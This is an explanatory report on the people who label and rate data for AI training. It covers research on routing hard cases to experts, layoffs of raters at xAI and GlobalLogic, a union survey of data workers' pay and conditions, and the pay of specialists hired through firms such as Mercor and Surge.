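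### Google's expert labels for unsafe ads

Google reported a much larger reduction in the training data it needed for models in its advertising business. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how they trained models to recognize ads that violate Google's policies, such as clickbait. These models classify ads and do not chat, but the problem of choosing which cases to send to people is the same.

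A language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless. Software then groups similar ads within each label, finds where clickbait and harmless groups overlap, and picks out pairs of ads there that are nearly alike but have opposite labels. The model probably has trouble classifying at least one ad in each pair. Experts label these ads, starting with the pairs that cover more of the variety in the data if the budget is too small for all of them. The researchers divide the expert labels at random, using one part to train the model and the other to test it. They repeat the cycle until the model's labels match the experts' as closely as the experts' labels match each other, or until the model stops improving.

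For comparison, Krause and Chang trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The expert version used roughly 400 training examples for an easier task and 250 for a harder one. The results are in Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance:

| Agreement | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
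| Larger model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A few hundred labels thus improved the larger model more than 100,000 had, and worked about as well as 100,000 for the smaller model. The reduction in these experiments was 250-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. The few hundred labels do not include the test examples that experts also had to label, about 250 for the easier task and 150 for the harder one.

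Much of the gain may have come from something other than routing. The expert and crowd sets differed in who labeled them, which ads they contained, and what share of those ads were violations (about 40 percent in the expert set and about 5 percent in the crowd set). Krause and Chang did not report results for experts labeling random ads or for crowdworkers labeling only the confusing ones. They say labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd data reliably, so the method depends on labelers who agree with one another unusually well.

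Requiring high agreement suits a company policy better than a question of value, as with OpenAI's screening of its labelers. Krause and Chang do not say who the experts were or how many took part, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed because of their knowledge, their training or a shared employer.

### Ignorance and disagreement

RLTHF and Google's method both send cases to people when the AI is confused. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) similarly seeks extra labels for near-ties, pairs whose two answers have almost the same score, because these are the most ambiguous. (The labels need not come from people. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an algorithm chose informative pairs and another AI model judged them.) But a near-tie can arise either because the AI has not learned what people prefer or because it has learned that they are divided.

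Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate these situations. The judge's job in this scheme is to predict how a group of people would divide, say 70 to 30, instead of naming a winner. If it predicts an even split and people do split evenly, it has made no error. The uncertainty about what the next person will choose then has two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement among people + the judge's ignorance of how they divide

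Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from disagreement among labelers aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from having too little data epistemic. Collecting more labels reduces only the epistemic kind, but a common rule for choosing which items to send to people ranks them by total uncertainty.

Lail's model treats the judge's prediction as if it were a handful of labels and adds the real ones to it. In a test on sentence pairs, a prediction turned out to be worth about five labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 80 percent of people will prefer answer A in one pair, and nobody has labeled it yet. In another pair it predicts an even split, and ten people have already divided five to five. The value of one more label, meaning the expected reduction in squared error, is:

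value = (1 − sum of squared shares) / (amount of evidence + 1)²

| | Unlabeled pair | Evenly split pair |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated division | 80–20 | 50–50 |
| Evidence, in labels | 5 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Value of one more label | 0.32 / 36 = 0.0089 | 0.50 / 256 = 0.0020 |

A rule based on total uncertainty would send people the evenly split pair first, even though labeling the other pair would be more than four times as useful.

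Lail first tried the idea on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true odds were known exactly. An AI judge read a description of each die and predicted how it would land. The model's estimate of the judge's ignorance tracked the judge's actual errors fairly well (rank correlation 0.66) and was almost unrelated to how unpredictable the dice were. The judge's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when the description was detailed and the judge's predictions were nearly perfect.

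The test with human data used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators had said whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Lail revealed between zero and ten of these labels per item, let each routing rule choose a tenth of the items for further labels, and measured how much closer the estimates came to the real division of opinion:

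| Rule for choosing items | Units of error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by total uncertainty did no better than picking items at random. Ranking by ignorance removed 83 percent more error, but ranking by number of labels did about as well, since the difference between 15.0 and 14.3 is well within chance. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with every sentence pair, so the items differed in little besides their number of labels.

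The evidence for the more elaborate rule is therefore thin. The version Lail had planned as the main test removed 12.7 units, which was not clearly better than total uncertainty, and 15.0 was the best result among seven rules. The data also concerned the meaning of sentences, not values. The experiment does support the claims that a judge's apparent confusion is a poor guide to where labels are useful, and that a company could do much better just by keeping count.

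### Where contested questions end up

Lail advises sending people the items on which the AI judge has too little information and holding back those on which people really disagree. This makes sense for a labeling budget but is awkward for questions of value, because the more evenly people divide, and the better the AI predicts the split, the less reason the system has to ask anyone else. Suppose ten annotators split five to five over whether a chatbot should write a joke about a religion. The rule would treat the question as well understood and spend the money on other items. But the chatbot will still either write the joke or decline, so somebody has to decide which, or leave it to a default that nobody set deliberately.

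The estimate also depends on whom the company has already asked, because disagreement in Lail's model is a property of a particular pool of annotators. More labels from the same pool would confirm the even split over the joke, but ten people of another age or faith might have voted nine to one. The rule does not prompt the company to recruit people from outside the pool.

RLTHF would treat the same joke differently because it doesn't estimate disagreement. A contested pair with a small reward gap can go to a single annotator, whose answer then counts four times. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) collects several opinions, but it estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers one "true" label. This may make annotators with minority views look unreliable.

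Treating disagreement as error is hard to defend as a general policy. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in human preference data by cause and found that most came from things like unclear requests and differences of taste in style. Many disputes are therefore less deep than the one about the joke. If annotators disagree because a request was vague, a clearer instruction may resolve more than another vote would. The paper also found that standard reward models and AI judges fail to account for such divisions. This is a problem for routing by disagreement too, because a judge that cannot recognize a split will treat some contested questions as settled.

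Some systems do send unclear cases to the people who write the rules. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built one for content moderation, in which an AI decides whether posts or videos break a policy. Besides "yes" and "no", the AI can answer that the evidence or the definition is inconclusive. If context is missing or an image is ambiguous, the item goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy has a gap, the response is to change the guidelines or retrain. However, these flags are the AI's own reports, and Lail's dice give reason not to rely on those.

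Bachar and colleagues choose how many items to escalate by weighing the cost of a review against the cost of a missed error. They calculate the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave. If reviewers got a raise and nothing else changed, they would escalate fewer cases. Harm to someone whose post the AI wrongly removed would count only as far as it drove customers away.

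*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a study of how to label tutoring sessions, used disagreements among several AI models labeling the same material to direct experts to weak points in the written instructions. In one version, an AI model turned the disagreements into questions for the experts and used their answers to rewrite the instructions. An expert who answers such a question affects how every later item of that kind is labeled, as someone who writes a rubric does.

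Routing can also be used to hear from more kinds of people. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimated how different age groups rate the politeness and offensiveness of short texts. Their software learned which groups an AI model predicted worst and collected more of the human labels from them. In the main tests, the worst-predicted group was people aged 50 and over. Their share of the politeness labels rose by a third, from an average of 9.2 to 12.2, and the error in their estimated politeness rating fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. Estimates for the other groups became less accurate, and the average error across all ages was slightly higher than with random sampling. Mehrotra and colleagues wanted to measure opinion, not train a chatbot, but their method shows that routing can be designed to ask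 more people when there is disagreement.

### How much weight one annotator has

When a system sends only the hard cases to people, they produce fewer labels, but each label may have more influence. Whether an individual annotator gains or loses influence depends mostly on how many annotators remain.

Take 100,000 pairs and 300 annotators who share the work equally, with one label per pair. Each person supplies 333 labels, or 0.33 percent of the total. Now suppose that routing sends only 6,000 pairs to people and that the software repeats each of these four times. The training set then has 24,000 human-labeled copies and 94,000 AI-labeled pairs, so people account for 24,000 / 118,000, or 20.3 percent of the weight:

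| | Labels per person | Share of all training weight per person | Share of the hard cases per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 annotators label everything | 333 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 30 annotators label the hard cases | 200 | 0.68% | 3.3% |
| 300 annotators label the hard cases | 20 | 0.07% | 0.33% |

If the workforce had stayed the same size, each person's overall weight would have fallen to about a fifth of what it was. It doubles only because 270 people were dropped. The break-even point is 61 annotators, so each one gains overall weight only if fewer than 61 remain.

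RLTHF works on a quarter of the data, which moves the break-even point but does not remove it. Of 25,000 pairs, people would label 6,000, and the 24,000 copies of those labels would outnumber the 19,000 remaining AI labels even before back-off excluded any. Human choices would then make up at least 56 percent of the reward model's training data, though people had labeled only 6 percent of the full dataset. With 30 annotators, each person's choices would make up about 1.9 percent of the training data, and with 300, about 0.19 percent. The break-even point would be 167 annotators.

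A company has good reasons to keep the smaller group. Twenty labels per person would hardly repay the cost of recruiting, testing and instructing 300 people. At the old workload of 333 labels each, 18 annotators could do the job. Hard cases may also call for specialists, who are scarcer and cost more. The algorithm doesn't require a smaller group, though, and a company that wanted a broad range of opinion on its hard cases could keep all 300 and accept the overhead.

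Even the number of annotators can mislead, because some do far more work than others. A better measure is the effective number of annotators, which is 1 divided by the sum of everyone's squared shares. If 30 people work equally, each has a share of 1/30 and the effective number is 30. Suppose instead that five of them do half the work evenly, at 10 percent each, while the other 25 do 2 percent each:

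1 / (5 × 0.10² + 25 × 0.02²) = 1 / 0.06 ≈ 17

The group of 30 is then about as concentrated as a group of 17 who share the work equally. If one person did half the work and the other 29 split the rest equally, the effective number would be just under 4. The measure ignores how similar people's views are, so 17 annotators who all passed the same test of agreement with a company's staff may represent fewer than 17 distinct views.

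The same calculation can set an upper limit on the effective number of annotators when the full size of the group is unknown. Early in the project that produced HH-RLHF, Anthropic found that roughly 20 people were supplying about 80 percent of the data. Even if those 20 contributed equally and thousands of others shared the rest, the effective number would have been at most 1 / (20 × 0.04²), or about 31. If that pattern held for the whole dataset, the "full human" standard that RLTHF set out to match came from no more than about 31 effective annotators.

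## General raters cut at xAI and Google

Two large groups of annotators shrank sharply in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot, Grok. GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters grade answers from Google's Gemini, dismissed hundreds. xAI said it wanted specialists and no longer needed most of its generalists, the annotators hired without professional knowledge of a field. GlobalLogic had recruited many raters for their advanced degrees but mostly used them as generalists.

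### Overnight tests at xAI

xAI hired many of its annotators directly and called them AI tutors. By September 2025 they were its largest team, with about 1,500 people, and xAI had added some 700 of those since February. It advertised tutor jobs at $45 to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Generalists did whatever needed doing, from labeling videos to writing.

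The layoffs took about a day. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports, citing Business Insider, that the team's new leader, Diego Pasini, told tutors on the night of Thursday, September 11, to pause their usual work and complete a series of tests by Friday morning. Some tests covered science and engineering, coding, finance or medicine. Others covered safety work, such as trying to provoke harmful answers, or labeling audio and video. Two were specific to Grok, one on "personality and model behaviour" and one for "shitposters and doomscrollers", slang for people who post crude jokes online and people who can't stop reading bad news.

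A medical test can have an answer key that most doctors would accept, but tests of a chatbot's personality or taste in jokes have no such key. Whoever wrote and scored those tests therefore needed some view of what Grok should be like, just as OpenAI's researchers needed a view of what their own model should be like when they screened labelers for InstructGPT.

It is unclear how much the tests affected who stayed. Outlook Business reports that more than 200 tutors acknowledged the message with a check mark and that over 100 replied with questions and concerns. Entrepreneur reports that more than 200 completed the tests. If the number who completed them was close to 200, that was only about 13 percent of the team, and xAI chose most of the people it kept on other grounds. In the days before, managers had met tutors one by one to review their work, and had asked some of them what their colleagues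 had contributed.

On Friday night xAI emailed the tutors it was dismissing to say that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The main chat channel for annotators had more than 1,500 members that afternoon and just over 1,000 by the evening, and the number was still falling. xAI cut off the dismissed tutors' access to its systems at once, but promised to pay them until their contracts ended or November 30. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* reports that when asked for comment, the company pointed to a public post in which it promised to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

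### Bankers, scientists and comedians

The post did not give the number of specialists that xAI meant to multiply by ten. When Entrepreneur checked, the company was listing 13 open tutor jobs. Nine months later, the team had hundreds of experts, according to an internal note. Tenfold growth would fit that figure only if xAI had started with fewer than 100 specialists. Otherwise, it either missed its target or made further cuts after reaching it.

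Much of the recruiting targeted fields with wealthy customers. *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that in March 2026 xAI was looking for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts. They would teach Grok to reason about tasks such as spreading a risky loan among many lenders or investing in companies near bankruptcy. A banker who ranks two answers about a risky loan is also ranking how bluntly each one warns the user, so the model probably learns some of the profession's habits along with its knowledge.

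xAI also sought accountants, scientists and comedians. The comedians suggest that it had come to treat at least one matter of taste as a specialty.

xAI then paused the recruiting drive, according to unnamed people with knowledge of the pause cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on June 3. The sources did not expect the pause to be permanent. Bhowmik (2026), summarizing the same reporting in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, attributes it to applicants overwhelming the human resources department. Bhowmik also mentions further layoffs in early March, which reached beyond the training team, and the departure of two managers, one responsible for medicine, law and science, the other for finance.

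On June 8 xAI replaced Pasini with Jack Garabedian, an engineer from Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. xAI had merged with SpaceX earlier in the year. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports the change from the same internal note that put the number of experts on the team in the hundreds. That is apparently the latest public figure for the team's size.

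By August, Musk had told a much larger group, SpaceX's employees, that they would be Grok's "parents" as it trained on company data (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*). People whose ordinary work becomes training data can influence a model without comparing two answers, and perhaps without thinking of themselves as annotators.

xAI can change Grok's political answers without any tutors, and does so by editing the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. They found that xAI's changes had moved the version on X toward conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to complaints from Musk. Musk says Grok is committed to political neutrality. An xAI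 spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence, engineered to pursue maximum truth", a claim that does not address the prompts or the tutors. A change to the system prompt can affect every new conversation the same day, whereas a tutor's label has an effect only after more training, in which it is mixed with everyone else's labels.

### Teachers and PhDs at GlobalLogic

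Google gets many of its raters through other companies. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, had about 1,800 people rating, labeling and training for Google's AI products in early 2025. Google does not publish a total, but Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that it may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

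*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how Ricardo Levario left a career of almost ten years in elementary schools and heard from a recruiter looking for teachers. In May 2023 he joined GlobalLogic's first group of 25 "super raters". He graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and then brought in staffing agencies to find more.

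Super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) lists writers, teachers and people from creative fields among them. Some expected a different job. Mariangela Mihai, an assistant professor of anthropology, took the work hoping for a career in AI ethics, and told The Christian Science Monitor that recruiters had misled her.

The wages were far below those that xAI advertised:

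| Group | Reported hourly pay |
|---|---|
| GlobalLogic generalist raters | From $16 |
| GlobalLogic super raters | $20 or more |
| Raters hired through staffing agencies | About two-thirds of their coworkers' wages |
| xAI tutors | $45 to $100 |

According to Fraizer, super raters did the same kind of work as generalists and earned more because of their degrees. GlobalLogic classified Levario as a temporary worker for a year and gave him no paid time off or holiday pay. He got a small raise when he was promoted, but 70 percent of the other promoted workers got none.

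### Five minutes on any subject

Raters also had little time for each task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes several raters' accounts of their working day. One rater at Digitive, a subcontractor of GlobalLogic, checked facts all day with five minutes for each task. A colleague called the "average estimated time", the target for finishing a task, "the almighty driver". At Telus, which also supplies raters to Google, a worker had five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if it ran for three hours. This worker believed that anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five.

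In December 2024 Google also changed its instructions for raters who did not understand a prompt's subject. The old guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or math. The new ones told them not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that one contractor objected, saying raters had skipped prompts so that someone better qualified could judge them more accurately.

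Google said in its defense that raters also judge style and format, which need no special knowledge. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems are working.

Most people can tell whether an answer about tax law is readable, but it is a mistake to treat a rating of the readable parts as a rating of the whole answer. A rater for the staffing firm Cynet told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a Gemini-type error in which a model recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and claimed that it could control the condition. The rater knew the claim was false, but others might have approved the answer because it was clear and well organized. Collecting more ratings from people with the same gap in their knowledge would not correct the result.

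Raters can have more influence than Google's second point suggests. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus, compares the results of two versions of the search algorithm side by side. If Google uses comparisons like these to decide which version to release, raters affect what users see even though no model trains on their scores. Some raters also produced training material. According to Levario, his rewritten answers and instructions were used this way.

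Time pressure could also make human ratings less independent of Gemini. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, said supervisors told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something, instead of researching it themselves. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who saw an AI's suggestions often adopted them. Raters who use Gemini to check its own answers may do the same, and Google would then be counting Gemini's output as human judgment.

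### Layoffs, and tasks about rating AI

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025, and by May it had about 1,400 raters on the Google contract. Rachael Sawyer, who worked there through a subcontractor, told Fraizer that people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. In August, more than 200 contract raters on Google's AI projects were laid off without warning, according to Goreja. Some feared they had trained the systems that replaced them.

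Raters had some reason to suspect that AI was replacing them. A Digitive worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity, "We've rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". Such work checks an AI judge, which can take over routine ratings if it passes. But raters don't see how the decision to cut staff is made, and budgets or competition for contracts could have led to the same layoffs. Another Digitive worker recalled a manager warning raters to get their times down because "we don't have this project yet". Showing that AI replaced these raters would require knowing how many ratings Google bought before and after the layoffs, and who or what produced them.

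The layoffs coincided with a dispute over pay and organizing. In January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal chat channels to send coworkers a survey about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later the company banned the social channels during working hours. In a recording, a manager encouraged staff to share jokes and memes but said money, days off and benefits were not appropriate topics to discuss with everyone. GlobalLogic dismissed Levario in February. It later dismissed a second super rater, Michael Bailey, who had sent other union members a recording of his own disciplinary meeting. The union told the federal labor board that Levario's dismissal was illegal retaliation.

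GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google told both Fraizer and Eidelson, "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet." It also told Eidelson that it chooses its suppliers carefully, requires them to treat their workers fairly and checks whether they follow its code of conduct.

The labor board rejected a similar argument from Google in April 2026, but its ruling covers writers and design analysts whom Google used through Accenture, not the GlobalLogic raters. *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the board ordered Google to bargain with the workers' union as a joint employer. Google said it would appeal (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*).

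### What 160 data workers reported

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 U.S. data workers between April and July 2025 to see whether such conditions were common, and interviewed 15 of them at length. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Content moderators could also take part, so not everyone in the sample labeled or rated AI output.

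The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. That makes $22,620 a year for someone who works all 52 weeks. Part-time employees, the largest group, earned a median of $14.60, while full-time employees earned $21.00 and independent contractors $20.50. Many respondents also spent time on the job that nobody paid for:

| Reported condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| On call when there are no tasks | 85% |
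| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay for time without tasks | 30% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Have health insurance through the employer | 23% |
| Have no mental health support from the employer | 62% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |

Unpaid waiting can lower the effective wage a good deal. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours earns $435 a week before tax. If they also spend eight unpaid hours waiting, they average $11.76 an hour over 37 hours. The minimum wage in Missouri, where Gill works, was then $13.75. Only 22 respondents had worked out their effective wage, and 73 percent of them believed it had fallen below the minimum at some point.

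Vendors also often suspend workers, sometimes through automated systems. Thirty-one percent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. One former worker for the platform Outlier was locked out for three months after being accused of breaking community guidelines, and got back in only because a friendly manager intervened.

The respondents had reservations about the quality of their work. Sixty-nine percent had time targets, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the job accurately. Only 14 percent found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and only 13 percent said they had been adequately trained for every task they received. A worker with a doctorate said the company had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but then gave them the same tasks as people without advanced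 degrees.

Many nevertheless wanted to keep the job, on better terms. They valued working from home and setting their own hours, especially if they were ill, disabled or caring for someone. A mother in Pennsylvania evaluated internet safety for Telus while her daughter played or napped. A Cynet contractor had left a campus job after catching Covid three times, and said that for some colleagues with disabilities the job was "not just a paycheck". About a third of respondents reported a disability, but of the 42 who answered a question about workplace accommodations, only three had an accommodation. Others described friendships with colleagues they knew only online, and pride in getting good at judging a model's accuracy and tone. These attractions may also help explain how vendors can fill the jobs at such low wages, since people who cannot commute have fewer alternatives.

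These figures may not describe data workers in general, because people with grievances had more reason to answer the survey and were more likely to see it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and passed it through worker networks. Their invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed support for organizations "working to build worker power" among its aims.

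The effect can be large. In the sample, 86 percent worried about meeting their financial obligations. Suppose that workers with such worries were three times as likely to respond as workers without them. If the true share is x, the share in the sample is:

3x / (3x + (1 − x)) = 0.86, which gives x ≈ 0.67

In that case about two-thirds of all data workers would have money worries, which is still a lot but a different finding. Nobody knows the real ratio, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would not reveal it. (The 86 percent is itself approximate. The report breaks it down into 63 percent who worry often and 26 percent who worry sometimes, which adds up to 89.)

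OpenAI's 2022 survey of its own labelers, nearly all of whom called their pay fair, probably leaned the other way.

The union's survey is strongest as evidence that some raters face unpaid waiting, unpaid tests and five-minute limits. Unhappy workers can still report these practices accurately, and the reports come from several vendors, so one bad manager is unlikely to be responsible. Discontent is also less likely to distort reports of wages than opinions, and the survey's median wage is close to the $16 that Fraizer gives for generalists at GlobalLogic. This only partly confirms the figure, since much of Fraizer's account also comes from union members. The survey cannot show what share of all US raters work under these conditions, or whether GlobalLogic treats its raters better or worse than its competitors.

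### Who stayed and who decided

xAI employed the tutors and made the decision itself, saying it would keep specialists and dismiss most generalists. It is unclear how xAI decided individual cases, because few people may have taken the tests. But the dismissed tutors at least knew which company had made the decision, and many could expect to be paid for up to eleven more weeks.

Google set the guidelines for the raters at GlobalLogic and paid for the work, but GlobalLogic or one of its subcontractors employed them, and Google referred complaints about working conditions to Hitachi. No comparable rule about who would stay emerged from the layoffs. Super raters earned a few dollars more per hour for their advanced degrees, but their daily work hardly differed from that of generalists, so the degrees gave GlobalLogic little reason to keep them.

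The shift toward specialists makes sense where the model's remaining mistakes are technical. An untrained rater cannot correct Grok on bond pricing or Gemini on neurology. But much of what chatbots do falls outside any profession. Users ask how to apologize to a sister, or whether a joke goes too far, and a credit analyst is no better qualified to judge those answers than the generalists who were dismissed. If a company keeps only specialists, that judgment falls to people it chose for other reasons, to an AI judge, or to whoever writes the system prompt. xAI seems to have recognized part of the problem, since it tested its tutors on personality and recruited comedians.

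## Professionals hired through Mercor, Surge AI and similar firms

xAI hired many of its specialists directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also get specialists from Mercor, a San Francisco company that places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake sell similar services.

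Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies. Its business changed in early 2024, when Scale AI asked it for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data (*Feeding the machine*). Demand later spread to fields such as finance and advertising, where no program can check the work, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. Investors now value Mercor at $10 billion and valued Surge at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

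### One worker's path

The fullest account of this work is *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One worker, Katya, had struggled as a freelance journalist and moved into content marketing, but found that AI had automated much of that work.

She saw an advertisement on LinkedIn for copywriting work at $45 an hour and up. It came from a company called Crossing Hurdles and led to Mercor's site, where she was told to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin. She found this suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she got an invitation from Mercor and did the interview. Melvin asked specific questions about her résumé, and she found the experience strange but mostly pleasant. After a few more weeks,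 Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

Mercor added Katya to a chat channel where hundreds of people were already working. They made up requests that someone might give a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and then wrote a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers called the customer "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was canceled. She had been counting on the money for an apartment deposit.

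Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes later. This time she graded conversations between chatbots and real users, many of whom were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Her third project was like the first, but she also had to find requests the model handled badly. She had no more time for each task than before, and earned $8 an hour less.

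Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. Applicants talk with an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid assessment. Those who pass become independent contractors on a project that may end early. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

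The stops and starts come partly from the way AI companies buy data. A company that finds its model weak in chemistry may order a batch of tasks from chemists, then pause the project to see whether the data helped. It may come back wanting something slightly different that takes longer to produce. The vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or asks people to work faster. Or the company may decide it now needs only organic chemists, and everyone else on the project loses the work. A senior employee at one large vendor told Dzieza that clients don't tell the vendors much either.

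### Who takes these jobs

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) divides the workers into laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and artists, employed people earning extra money, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Individual accounts fit these groups. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, turned to Mercor after losing 85 percent of her work in a year. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, mentions a 30-year-old video editor and a car journalist who was laid off in 2024. Amanda Brown took jobs through Mercor and Handshake while working as an assistant professor of biology in Texas.

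Journalists are useful to AI companies because much of the work is essentially editing. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes it as judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured. The weak job market also helps the vendors recruit. Handshake, which began as a job site for students and graduates, reported in August 2025 that job postings had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26 percent. By then it had also started directing its users to AI training work.

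These firms mostly publicize the size and credentials of their workforces. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling recording artists. None of this shows how many of the workers are women, how old they are, where they live or how they vote. OpenAI's 2022 survey covered only 19 labelers, but it reported more of this information than anything Mercor or Surge appears to have published about their far larger workforces.

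Even Mercor's listing for generalists requires either recent postgraduate study or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" with two to three years of experience, which excludes most adults in any country. Only 18 percent of the openings on the job board AITraining.jobs accept applicants worldwide. Workers chosen this way probably differ from the public in class and politics, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much.

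### Advertised and earned pay

The same board, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, and a typical range of $35 to $150. Pay depends heavily on the firm. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares each firm's median advertised rate within a field:

| Field | Highest firm median | Lowest firm median |
|---|---|---|
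| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the gap exists because the firms recruit in different countries. But among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying firm advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in the typical kind of work. The widest gap was in a category that combines law, medicine and finance, where Surge's median was $300 and Volga's was $24. That category could include both surgeons and bookkeepers, so the two firms may be hiring for different work.

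The highest rates are for narrow specialties. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and experts in condensed matter physics $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Surge has offered startup chief executives and venture capital partners as much as $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

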